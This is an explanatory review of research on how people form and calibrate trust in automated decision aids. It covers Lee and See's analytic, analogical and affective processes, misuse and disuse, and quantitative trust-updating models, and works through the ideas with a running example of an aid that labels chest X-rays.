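# How people form trust in automated decision aids: analytic and analogical processes

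## Trust, reliance and calibration in the use of decision aids

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, classification, warning or answer, which the person may accept or reject. Examples include cockpit alarms, software that marks suspicious patches on medical scans, and chatbots when people ask them for advice. Research on how people use decision aids developed in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since taken up the subject too.

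People using a decision aid often cannot tell whether a given output is right, and they may rely on a faulty aid or reject a useful one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives examples of both errors. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

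Suppose a hospital buys an aid that labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The aid is right on 90% of adult films but only 60% of films of small children. Nine in ten of the hospital's films show adults, so the aid is right on 87% of films overall. A doctor working without the aid is right on 80% of films of both adults and small children.

### Why people need trust, and what it is

The doctor could do without trust if she studied how the aid turns an image into a label and judged, film by film, whether the method suits the case. But she has no time for this, and the workings of a modern image classifier are hard to follow even for the people who built it. Checking every label from scratch would take as much effort as reading the film unaided. Lee and See argue that trust guides the decision to rely on a system when it is too complex for anyone to understand completely and when situations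 arise that no procedure covers. They take the idea from research on organisations, where trust replaces supervision once managers can no longer watch the work directly, and matters less where fixed procedures settle most questions.

"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. A doctor using an aid that labels chest X-rays meets these conditions. She wants a correct diagnosis, she does not know whether the aid's label is right, and a missed pneumonia would harm her patient. If another test had already settled the diagnosis, she would not need to trust the aid about that X-ray.

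*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely accepted, but they define trust as an attitude. They use a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness is an intention, so it is a step closer to behaviour than an attitude is. Workload, self-confidence and much else also affect what people intend and do, and Lee and See argue that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour would mix those influences in with trust.

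Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from behaviour, defining it as the willingness to take a risk rather than the act of taking one. They point out that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Similarly, if a hospital orders a doctor to accept a decision aid's labels, her compliance is weak evidence that she trusts the aid.

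### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting of their own will. Because an X-ray classifier has no will of its own, some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust one.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on artificial intelligence (AI) but cannot genuinely trust it. Trust involves confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent, and vulnerability if it fails. AI can meet all three conditions. For Ryan, however, genuine trust also requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment for which it can bear responsibility. AI has no feelings towards its users and cannot take blame, so users can only predict its behaviour from past performance, which Ryan classes as reliance. The usual test for distinguishing trust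 from reliance is whether the other party can betray us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry explains the philosopher Annette Baier's view with the example of a broken alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI may draw responsibility away from the companies that make and deploy it.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if the philosophers are right about genuine trust, people may still treat machines as things to trust. The evidence suggests that they do. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research in which people form impressions of an artificial agent's warmth as well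 as its competence. Ryan answers a similar proposal by arguing that such trust is misplaced. Even if it is, it can still lead a doctor to accept a wrong label, so anyone who wants to explain her decision has to study it.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* rejects the premise that all trust is directed at agents. A climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold, and if it fails, her reaction is much sharper than disappointment. Nguyen presents this as another form of trust, alongside the trust people place in each other. The account fits decision aids rather well. A doctor who accepts an aid's label after worrying over it relies on the aid without trusting it in Nguyen's sense, much as a walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on ground she keeps testing.

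Much of this dispute is about words. Lee and See's definition of trust does not require goodwill, so it comes close to what Ryan calls reliance. "Reliance" also has different meanings in the two literatures. Many philosophers use it for a state of mind, planning on something happening, while human factors researchers use it for behaviour, either following the aid's output or leaving the task to it. From here on, "reliance" refers to the behaviour.

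The objection is stronger when applied to motives. Lee and See hold that trust draws on information about what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its makers built it (purpose). People take in this information through analysis, analogy and feeling. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. If so, a doctor who wonders whose interests the X-ray aid serves is asking about the company that sells it.

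### Trusting an aid and following it

Everett and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday talk about "trust in AI". Actual trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust. For the X-ray aid, this depends mainly on its accuracy, which is 90% on adults and 60% on small children. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the doctor thinks the aid is. Trust is her resulting attitude, and trusting behaviour is what she does with the aid's label. In the standard model, each of these influences the next but does not fully determine it. Engineers could raise the aid's accuracy on children's films to 85% without any doctor noticing, and a confident sales brochure could make doctors think the aid was more accurate when the software hadn't changed.

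Perceived trustworthiness and trust are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice. Many questionnaires ask whether a system is reliable, which concerns its perceived trustworthiness, but count the answer as a measure of trust. Everett and colleagues doubt that the two can or even should be cleanly separated, though they note that ratings of a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust in it.

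Some people report that they trust an AI system but still do not use it, for instance because new technology makes them anxious or because the stakes seem high. Lee and See add that an operator may not have time to switch the automation on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Less research has examined the opposite case, reliance without declared trust. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), yet the models persuaded them just as much. In a further study, participants talked with a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how far it persuaded them. These findings may not apply to X-rays,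 because a moral dilemma has no later test result to show who was right. Everett and colleagues also observe that researchers often treat this kind of change of mind as persuasion, not trust. Still, the findings are a reason for caution about inferring trust from behaviour or predicting behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard names for the two ways of relying badly. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not allow for how rare the danger is. (They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the result.)

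The harm from each is easy to work out for the X-ray aid. This example assumes 1,000 films, 900 of adults and 100 of children, and a doctor who either follows the aid on every film in a group or ignores it for that group.

| What the doctor does | Errors on adult films | Errors on children's films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid throughout | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Follows the aid throughout | 90 | 40 | 130 |
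| Follows it on adult films only | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Following the aid on children's films is misuse and adds 20 errors, while ignoring it on adult films is disuse and adds 90. Even under the best of these policies, the doctor makes a mistake by following the aid on 90 adult films. These mistakes count as overreliance if the term means following the aid when its output is wrong, but they do not count as misuse if that means relying on the aid when ignoring it would give better results overall, because the doctor could not tell on which films the aid was wrong.

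*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines misuse (relying on an aid too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) as departures from rational choice, in which people rely on an aid whenever that maximises gains or minimises losses. To measure both in an experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues counted errors on individual decisions. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before answering, they saw the answer of a "contrast detector" that they knew to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They erred on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, and this pattern held at every level of accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as more misuse than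 disuse. That is plausible, but some photographs may have been hard for both the aid and the person, so a shared error does not prove that the person followed the aid.

In related studies, the same researchers showed the detector's verdict only after participants had committed to their own answers. At the end, participants chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. When participants in one of these experiments explained their choice in writing, only 23% said that they trusted the aid less than themselves, so distrust explains the choice at most in part. The experiments suggest that the same sort of aid can produce misuse or disuse depending on when people see its output and what they have to decide. However, this comparison is between separate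 studies that involved quite different decisions, one about a single photograph and the other about whose answers would determine participants' pay.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Bad reliance stems partly from trust that does not fit the aid. Lee and See describe the fit with several terms, which are easiest to follow if trust is expressed as the percentage of films that the doctor expects the aid to get right. (This is a simplification, since an attitude has no natural unit.)

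Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. If the aid is right on 90% of adult films, a doctor who expects 90% is well calibrated for those films. One who expects 99% overtrusts the aid, and one who expects 70% distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense that trust falls short of capability. Distrust matters more here than its size suggests, because a doctor who expects 70% from the aid and knows that she is right on 80% of the films will sensibly ignore it and make twice as many mistakes as the aid would.

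Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the aid's accuracy drops from 90% on adult films to 60% on children's. If the doctor's expectation drops only from 90% to 85%, her resolution is poor. Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. A doctor who expects 70% on adult films and 40% on children's has the 30-point difference right but is 20 points too low on both.

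Functional specificity describes whether trust attaches to a particular function or mode of the aid or to the system as a whole. A doctor who knows only the aid's overall accuracy, 87%, and expects it on every film is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole. For children's films, however, her expectation is 27 points too high, so she will follow the aid on those films when she should not. This is probably the easiest mismatch to miss, because an overall accuracy figure does not reveal it even when the figure is correct.

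Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, including changes caused by the situation. Suppose the hospital installs a new X-ray machine on Monday, and the aid's accuracy on adult films falls to 70% until engineers adjust the software on Friday. If the doctor's trust has high temporal specificity, it falls that week and then recovers. If the specificity is low, her trust reflects the aid's long-run record and hardly changes, so she keeps following the aid even though it is now less accurate than she is. Lee and See regard high specificity as helpful because it makes trust more likely to match the aid's capability at a given moment, but this holds only if trust follows real changes in capability. An aid whose accuracy stays at 90% still gets one adult film in ten wrong, and a doctor who loses trust after each error is reacting to chance.

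## The analytic, analogical and affective processes in Lee and See's account

A doctor may expect the X-ray aid to be right on 90% of adult films because she has counted its errors, read the maker's brochure or heard a colleague praise it. Lee and See set out a model of how such expectations form and change. Information about an aid reaches a person through its display, its documentation, training and other people. The person processes this information by analysis, analogy and feeling, and so forms trust. Trust influences whether the person intends to rely on the aid and whether they actually do, and what the aid does next supplies new information.

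### Performance, process and purpose

For the X-ray aid, performance information might be its accuracy on the last thousand films. Process information might be that it looks for disease by comparing one lung with the other. A doctor who knows this can judge whether the method suits the film in front of her. Purpose information shows whether the makers intended a given use. If they built the aid to sort films of adults in emergency departments, using it on a children's ward is outside its purpose.

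Lee and See took these categories from a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray and matched them to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities on which Mayer and colleagues based trust between people. They also sorted the terms from fourteen accounts of trust into the same categories, though not always consistently. Predictability counts as performance in their definitions but as process in their entry for a 1967 study. Still, operators seem to distinguish the categories to some extent. When Lee and Moray asked people running a simulated milk pasteurisation plant to rate their trust on a separate scale for each category, changes in the system's performance affected the performance ratings more than the other two.

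People also use one kind of information about an aid to infer another. A doctor who sees the aid repeatedly miss disease that affects both lungs may guess that it works by comparing one lung with the other. If she already knows how it works, she can predict those misses. She may also use the design to infer what the makers cared about, or their stated aim to infer how the aid probably works.

Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences clash with what the person observes, or with each other. For example, they cite research on managers, who badly damage trust when their actions contradict their stated intentions. An aid might damage trust in the same way if its makers advertise it as a cautious safety check but it labels doubtful films as normal.

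Trust that rests on only one of these bases is fragile, because a single piece of bad news can undermine it completely. A doctor who knows only the aid's record has little choice but to take five errors in a row as a sign that the record was misleading. If she also knows that the aid compares a patient's two lungs, and that all five patients had disease on both sides, she can go on trusting it for other patients. Lee and See base the general claim on research on trust between people, which found that trust with several bases was more stable, and that trust based on understanding someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on their reliable behaviour. They think this helps explain why trust in automation has looked robust in some studies and fragile in others. Robust trust can still be badly calibrated, because a doctor who can explain away every error may keep trusting an aid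 that has become worse.

### Analysis and analogy

People can process any of this information analytically, analogically or affectively. A doctor told that an aid is 90% accurate may calculate how many mistakes to expect, group it with other accurate machines she has used, or simply feel reassured.

The analytic process comes from rational choice theory. Lee and See cite the political theorist Russell Hardin for the view that people decide whom to trust by using what they know of the other party's motives and interests. They also report the economist Oliver Williamson's view that trust in business is mainly one part of a rational analysis of risk. On this view, people use experience to estimate how likely each outcome is, then calculate the expected value of trusting by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

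The doctor reads 80% of films correctly herself, so if all errors are equally serious, she should follow the aid whenever she estimates its accuracy at more than 80%. Suppose it gets 36 of her first 40 adult films right. That is 90%, so she follows it. It then gets 6 of the next 10 right, for a total of 42 out of 50, or 84%, and she still follows it. After it gets 5 of the next 10 right, the total is 47 out of 60, or 78%, and she goes back to reading the films herself.

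Lee and See consider this kind of calculation a useful standard for how much a person should trust, but they doubt that it describes how trust usually develops. The calculation requires more mental capacity than people have, and studies show that expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative. The doctor would have to remember the outcomes of 60 films, and later tests would not confirm many of those outcomes.

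The analogical process takes less effort. A person links the aid to something she already trusts or distrusts, or applies a rule about when such things deserve trust. Lee and See draw on a 1999 review by Roderick Kramer, who studies trust in organisations. According to Kramer, people decide whether to trust someone by observing them directly, by hearing from others who have, and by presuming that anyone who holds a certain role or follows certain standards and procedures will be trustworthy. People trust an engineer they have never met because they trust how engineers are trained and regulated. A doctor might similarly trust an X-ray aid because a regulator approved it, or because radiologists at another hospital speak well of it.

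Rules can support trust in much the same way. In 1993, Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth distinguished institutional trust, which depends on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules, from interpersonal trust, which depends on shared values. They found that legalistic remedies do not restore trust after someone has violated those values, and may damage it further. If doctors came to believe that the X-ray company had hidden its aid's failures, a new certification procedure might do little to restore their trust.

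Category-based trust is also limited because the category describes normal conditions. Regulatory approval may be a good guide to how the aid performs on ordinary films but a poor one when the hospital's scanner is faulty. People can also put an aid in the wrong category. Lee and See give the example of an aid that follows the etiquette of a competent colleague, which may lead users to expect the same competence from it.

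"Analogical" is a loose label for these examples, which have in common that the person adopts an existing judgement instead of working one out. Hearing from another radiologist that the aid missed three tumours is not an analogy in the ordinary sense, and a doctor could also add those three errors to her own count and analyse the total.

Lee and See compare the analytic and analogical processes to a scheme the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. In knowledge-based behaviour, people use a mental model of how a system works to form and evaluate plans, as they do in the analytic process. In rule-based behaviour, which Lee and See compare to the analogical process, people recognise a situation and carry out the action that goes with it. Someone who follows a decision aid because the regulator approved it is applying a rule of this kind. The comparison helps explain why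 analogy is quick and why it can fail in unfamiliar situations, where the usual pairing of situation and action no longer holds. Rasmussen's scheme also includes skill-based behaviour, which is smooth, practised action that needs little conscious attention, but Lee and See do not match it to the affective process.

### Feeling and its influence on analysis

In Lee and See's account, trust is ultimately an affective response, although analysis and analogy contribute to it. The feelings that matter most arise when an aid confirms or violates a person's expectations, which the person often hasn't put into words. A doctor who feels uneasy at a label may look again at a film she was about to pass. She may not be able to say what bothered her, but the feeling has directed her limited attention to a case that needs it. Lee and See add that feelings can guide people when no rule applies and they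 lack the time or capacity to reason through a decision.

Lee and See support the importance of feeling with research on patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. These patients could still reason, but their emotions and decisions were impaired. In a gambling task, they made much worse choices than healthy players and lacked their bodily response to a large loss. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly ahead of risky choices, and to avoid them, before they consciously recognised the risk.

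Lee and See also propose that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings. A doctor who feels let down by the aid may then notice its errors more than its successes and interpret an ambiguous result as another failure. Showing her the accuracy figures would affect her feelings less than her feelings affect her analysis. Lee and See support this asymmetry with work by George Loewenstein and colleagues on feelings and risk, not an experiment with automation. The gambling studies don't establish it either. They suggest that people need emotion to choose well, which could be true even if analysis influenced emotion just as much.

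Findings about feelings between people also may not fully apply to machines. In a brain-imaging study that Lee and See describe, people played a game in which both players could gain by cooperating. One region linked to cooperation became active with both human and computer partners, while another did so only with humans.

### Muir's stages and why they can run in reverse

Before Lee and See's review, the best-known account of how trust in machines develops came from Bonnie Muir. She adapted a theory of close relationships by John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, in which people first trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do. They later come to see the partner as a dependable person, and finally have faith that the partner will be caring in situations they have never faced together. Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order. Predictability corresponds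 roughly to Lee and See's performance, dependability to process, and faith to purpose.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested this with operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operators rated the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust early on, but dependability later became the best predictor, and finally predictability did. This was the reverse of the order Muir had proposed.

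Lee and See explain the reversal by the information that operators had. At the start, operators had a written description of what the automation was for but little experience of using it, so they had mainly its purpose to base trust on. Couples usually have no such description of each other when they meet. Lee and See conclude that trust builds on whichever kind of information is available, rather than developing through performance, process and purpose as stages. They find a parallel in temporary work groups, whose members have to trust each other before they have any shared history.

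Jieun Lee (2020) later tried to repeat the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* and found neither order. Lee rebuilt the plant simulation and tested twelve male students in Japan, then excluded three because they let the plant crash. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating explained on its own.

| When participants answered | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
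|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After running the plant without faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability came first every time. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiment, and notes that the new participants left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original. Cultural differences and missing details of the original simulation may also have played a part. The percentages are imprecise because there were nine participants and their ratings correlated strongly with each other. The wording of the questions matters too, because Lee measured dependability by asking how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to asking whether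 they trusted it. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lee translated the questions from Muir and Moray, who got a different result.

A further experiment with engineering students again found that dependability was the best predictor at most points, although faith became the best predictor once participants understood how all the parts of the plant worked. These results count against any fixed order that begins with faith or predictability. They are less of a problem for Lee and See's explanation, which allows for any order, but that also makes it hard to test unless researchers vary what people know about an aid and predict the order in advance.

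### The feedback loop

Trust affects whether people use an aid, and using it affects what they learn about it. Lee and See argue that this loop can turn small differences in initial trust into large ones. For example, two doctors might each be right on 80% of films of adult patients and have an aid that shows its label only on request. One doctor expects the aid to be right on 79% of these films, and the other expects 81%. The first never asks for a label, so she learns nothing about the aid and still expects 79%. The second uses the aid, sees that it is right on about 90% of films, and comes to expect that. The gap between their expectations has grown from 2 percentage points to about 11, although neither doctor made an obvious mistake.

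Lee and See suggest that such a loop may explain why some operators in experiments end up using only automatic control and others only manual control. That is plausible, but differences in operators' skill or self-confidence could produce a similar pattern.

The strength of the effect depends on how much of the aid's performance a person can see without relying on it. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller cannot see how well it would have done, but a doctor can ignore the labels an aid prints on every film and still compare them with later test results.

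The loop can also sustain too much trust. People tend to check a highly trusted aid less often, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust may keep growing even when faults occur.

Timing matters as well, because trust takes a while to catch up with changes in an aid. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation, in which a fault's effect is greatest at once and then fades exponentially, explained 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' patterns of reliance in one analysis. The simplest equation of this kind is

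dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is the aid's capability and τ, the time constant, determines how slowly trust changes. The further trust is from capability, the faster it moves towards it.

In the hospital example, the new X-ray machine reduces the aid's accuracy on adult films from 90% to 70% between Monday and Friday. If the doctor's trust starts at 90% and τ is two days, her trust falls below her own accuracy of 80% after about a day and a half, and she stops using the aid. If τ is ten days, her trust is still at 83% on Friday, and she has spent the week following an aid that is less accurate than she is. The term "high temporal specificity" describes a short time constant.

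The doctor who stopped using the aid on Tuesday may be able to see its labels only by using it. If so, she will not notice that engineers fixed it on Friday, and her trust will not recover as the equation predicts. Lee and See offer this as one reason why operators in an early experiment never fully regained their trust in automation after its reliability improved.

### How later models changed the scheme

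In 2015, after reviewing experiments published between 2002 and 2013, Hoff and Bashir proposed a model that divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from a person's knowledge of the system, which she gains both before using it (including from its reputation and her experience with similar technology) and while using it.

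These layers are compatible with the three processes, since the layers describe where trust comes from and the processes describe how a person handles information. Lee and See treat reputation under analogy, while Hoff and Bashir place it under learned trust. The layers help explain why two doctors might begin at 79% and 81%, a difference that Lee and See's feedback loop starts from.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) changes Lee and See's account more substantially. It summarises their three processes but bases its own model, MATCH, on the distinction between systematic and heuristic processing from persuasion research. A person processing systematically examines the content carefully, while someone processing heuristically notices a cue, such as a familiar brand or a good rating, and applies a rule of thumb to it. People tend to use heuristics when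 they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content.

The systematic route is close to analysis, and the heuristic one covers much of what Lee and See call analogy. MATCH also clearly separates the aid's real qualities from the cues that people see, which the aid's makers choose. In one survey of 2,500 web users that Liao and Sundar cite, people mentioned design more often than any other cue when judging a website. Even process information, such as an explanation of how the aid reached its label, may work only as a cue, without prompting analysis, if doctors trust the aid more because it offers an explanation but never examine the content.

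*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, keeps performance, process and purpose, along with the idea that people update their trust as they use a system. Like MATCH, it separates the cues a machine provides from what the user perceives. It then classifies people's attitudes by whether their feelings are positive or negative and how much mental effort they make. High effort produces suspicion when feelings are negative and curiosity when they are positive. Low effort produces underreliance when feelings are negative and complacency when they are positive. Well-calibrated trust and distrust lie in between, with moderate effort.

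In this arrangement, feeling is no longer a separate process alongside analysis and analogy. Every attitude has some emotional tone, and quick and careful thinking are two ends of one scale. Data may or may not be able to separate the three processes well enough to decide between these schemes. One problem with the arrangement is that it lists underreliance as an attitude, which blurs the distinction between trust and reliance, because underreliance is something people do. It is also unclear why calibration should require moderate effort, since a doctor who trusts a well-tested aid because a strict regulator approved it may be well calibrated after hardly any thought.

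The Air Force researchers also propose when each kind of information matters. Purpose matters most at the beginning, performance is necessary for trust once people start using the system, and process matters mainly after an error or an unexpected outcome. The claim about purpose fits Muir and Moray's finding that faith came first. The claim about process seems to conflict with Jieun Lee's results, in which dependability, the counterpart of process, predicted trust from the first use of the automatic pump. But participants who said they could count on the pump to do its job had not necessarily thought about how it worked, so the questionnaire may have produced the apparent conflict.

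## How people learn from an aid's successes and failures

A doctor who keeps count of the X-ray aid's errors must decide how much each new result should change her estimate of its accuracy. She will drop a good aid after a few errors in one morning if she reacts too strongly, but she may keep using a poor one for months if she reacts too weakly. When an aid's accuracy stays the same, there is a standard statistical method for calculating how much to change the estimate, which provides a baseline for judging how people learn.

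### An ideal learner

The standard method, called Beta-Binomial updating, describes the doctor's belief about the aid's accuracy with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0% to 100% whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly, α counts successes and β counts failures, including imaginary ones that stand for what she believed before she saw any films. She adds 1 to α for each right label and 1 to β for each wrong one. Her best estimate of the accuracy is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β).

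Suppose she starts with Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, as if she had already seen the aid get 8 films out of 10 right. She then checks ten films, and the aid is right on 6. Her belief becomes Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 70%, halfway between the 80% she expected and the 60% she observed, because the ten imaginary films and the ten real ones count equally. If she had started with Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean but the weight of 100 films, the same results would have lowered her estimate only to 78%. Two doctors who both expect 80% can therefore react differently to the same ten films without either making a mistake.

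An ideal learner who expects an aid to be right more often than not also reacts more to a failure than to a success, so a stronger reaction to failures is not in itself a bias. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, the doctor's estimate of 80% rises to about 82% after one right label or falls to about 73% after one wrong label. The failure has four times the effect because the doctor thought a success was four times as likely.

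The method gives old and new results equal weight, which works well if the aid's accuracy stays the same but can badly mislead the doctor if it changes. If the aid has been right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays of adults and a new X-ray machine then reduces its accuracy to 70%, her estimate will still be about 88% after another 100 X-rays. A learner who expects such changes should give old results less weight.

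### How much failures count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted this method to describe real people. In their model, a success adds a weight ws to α and a failure adds a weight wf to β, and both weights can differ from person to person. If both are 1, the person is an ideal learner. If they differ, trust in an aid with constant accuracy r eventually settles at

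r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

The X-ray aid is right on 90% of adult films. A doctor who counts each failure three times as heavily as each success will eventually estimate its accuracy at 75%. Since she reads 80% of films correctly herself, she will stop using an aid that makes half as many errors as she does. More experience will not correct her estimate, because she will keep giving failures too much weight.

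Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated threat-detection drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. For most people, the model fit best when it weighted failures more heavily than successes.

A larger experiment found a more complicated pattern. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 people a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time and told them after each trial whether it had been right. Sorting participants by their average trust and by how closely the model fitted their ratings produced three groups.

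| Group | People | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bayesian decision makers" | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| "Disbelievers" | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| "Oscillators" | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The largest group gave successes slightly more weight than failures. Averaged over everyone, failures weighed more (2.57 against 1.64), but about half of the weight on failures came from the 25 disbelievers, who trusted the detector very little throughout. The oscillators' ratings swung too widely for the model to fit. The name "Bayesian" overstates what set the largest group apart, since the model fitted the disbelievers almost as well. It means that people's trust changed smoothly in response to the detector's record, but they did not necessarily arrive at the right level of trust.

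Disbelievers lost points on the participants' other task, which was to keep a drifting circle on a target. Participants could not see that task while they were looking for threats, and disbelievers checked the detector's result for themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. They did not detect threats significantly better.

### Whether people judge the aid or the result

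People may also react to things that reveal little about the aid, such as whether an error did any harm. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with a memory task. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and later tried to pick out each one when it was paired with a new picture. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw which one an "image recognition algorithm" suggested, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The table shows how trust changed after each common combination of events.

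| Person's first answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as far after a wrong suggestion as it rose after a right one. This confirms, as Yang and colleagues say, that failures have more influence than successes. It does not show that participants gave failures too much weight, because an ideal learner who expected the aid to be right 75% of the time would show the same ratio.

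The evidence of bias is stronger for cases where the aid was wrong and the person had started with the right answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the person switched to the aid's answer but by only 3.7 if they kept their own, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome. With the X-ray aid, a doctor who overruled a wrong label would lose too little trust in the aid, even though the next doctor might have followed that label. Yang and colleagues expected a matching effect for right suggestions, but the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 points was not statistically significant.

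They also found that a correct suggestion raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong (by 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 when it had been right). They call this a contrast effect and count it as another bias, but it may be reasonable. A picture that the person failed to recognise was probably hard, so getting it right is better evidence of the aid's skill. The reverse effect, a larger fall in trust when the aid missed something the person had got right, was only marginally significant in this study. But *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which operators lost more trust when automation failed on easy tasks than when it failed on hard ones.

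The aid's overall accuracy did not significantly affect how much trust changed after each success or failure. It did affect final trust, because a less accurate aid fails more often. If trust rises by 1.5 points after each success and falls by 4.5 after each failure, it will increase over time for an aid that is right more than 75% of the time and decrease for one that is right less often. The final trust ratings were 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time.

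In a well-known 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues made a stronger claim about failures, that people wrongly abandon algorithms after seeing them err. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. Similarly, Dzindolet and colleagues found that 81% of participants chose to be paid for their own answers after learning that the aid had done far better. High expectations may be part of the cause, because errors are more surprising to someone who assumes that machines are almost perfect.

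However, people do not always show algorithm aversion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that other research has found "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust computers too much. In their own study, participants often kept following a language model after it had been wrong four times in a row.

### Faults and recovery in a simulated plant

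Equipment breaks down and engineers repair it, so the people who run it need to notice when its reliability changes. John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust follows such changes in a 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

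Lee and Moray described these ratings with a time-series model, an equation that predicts each value from earlier ones. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

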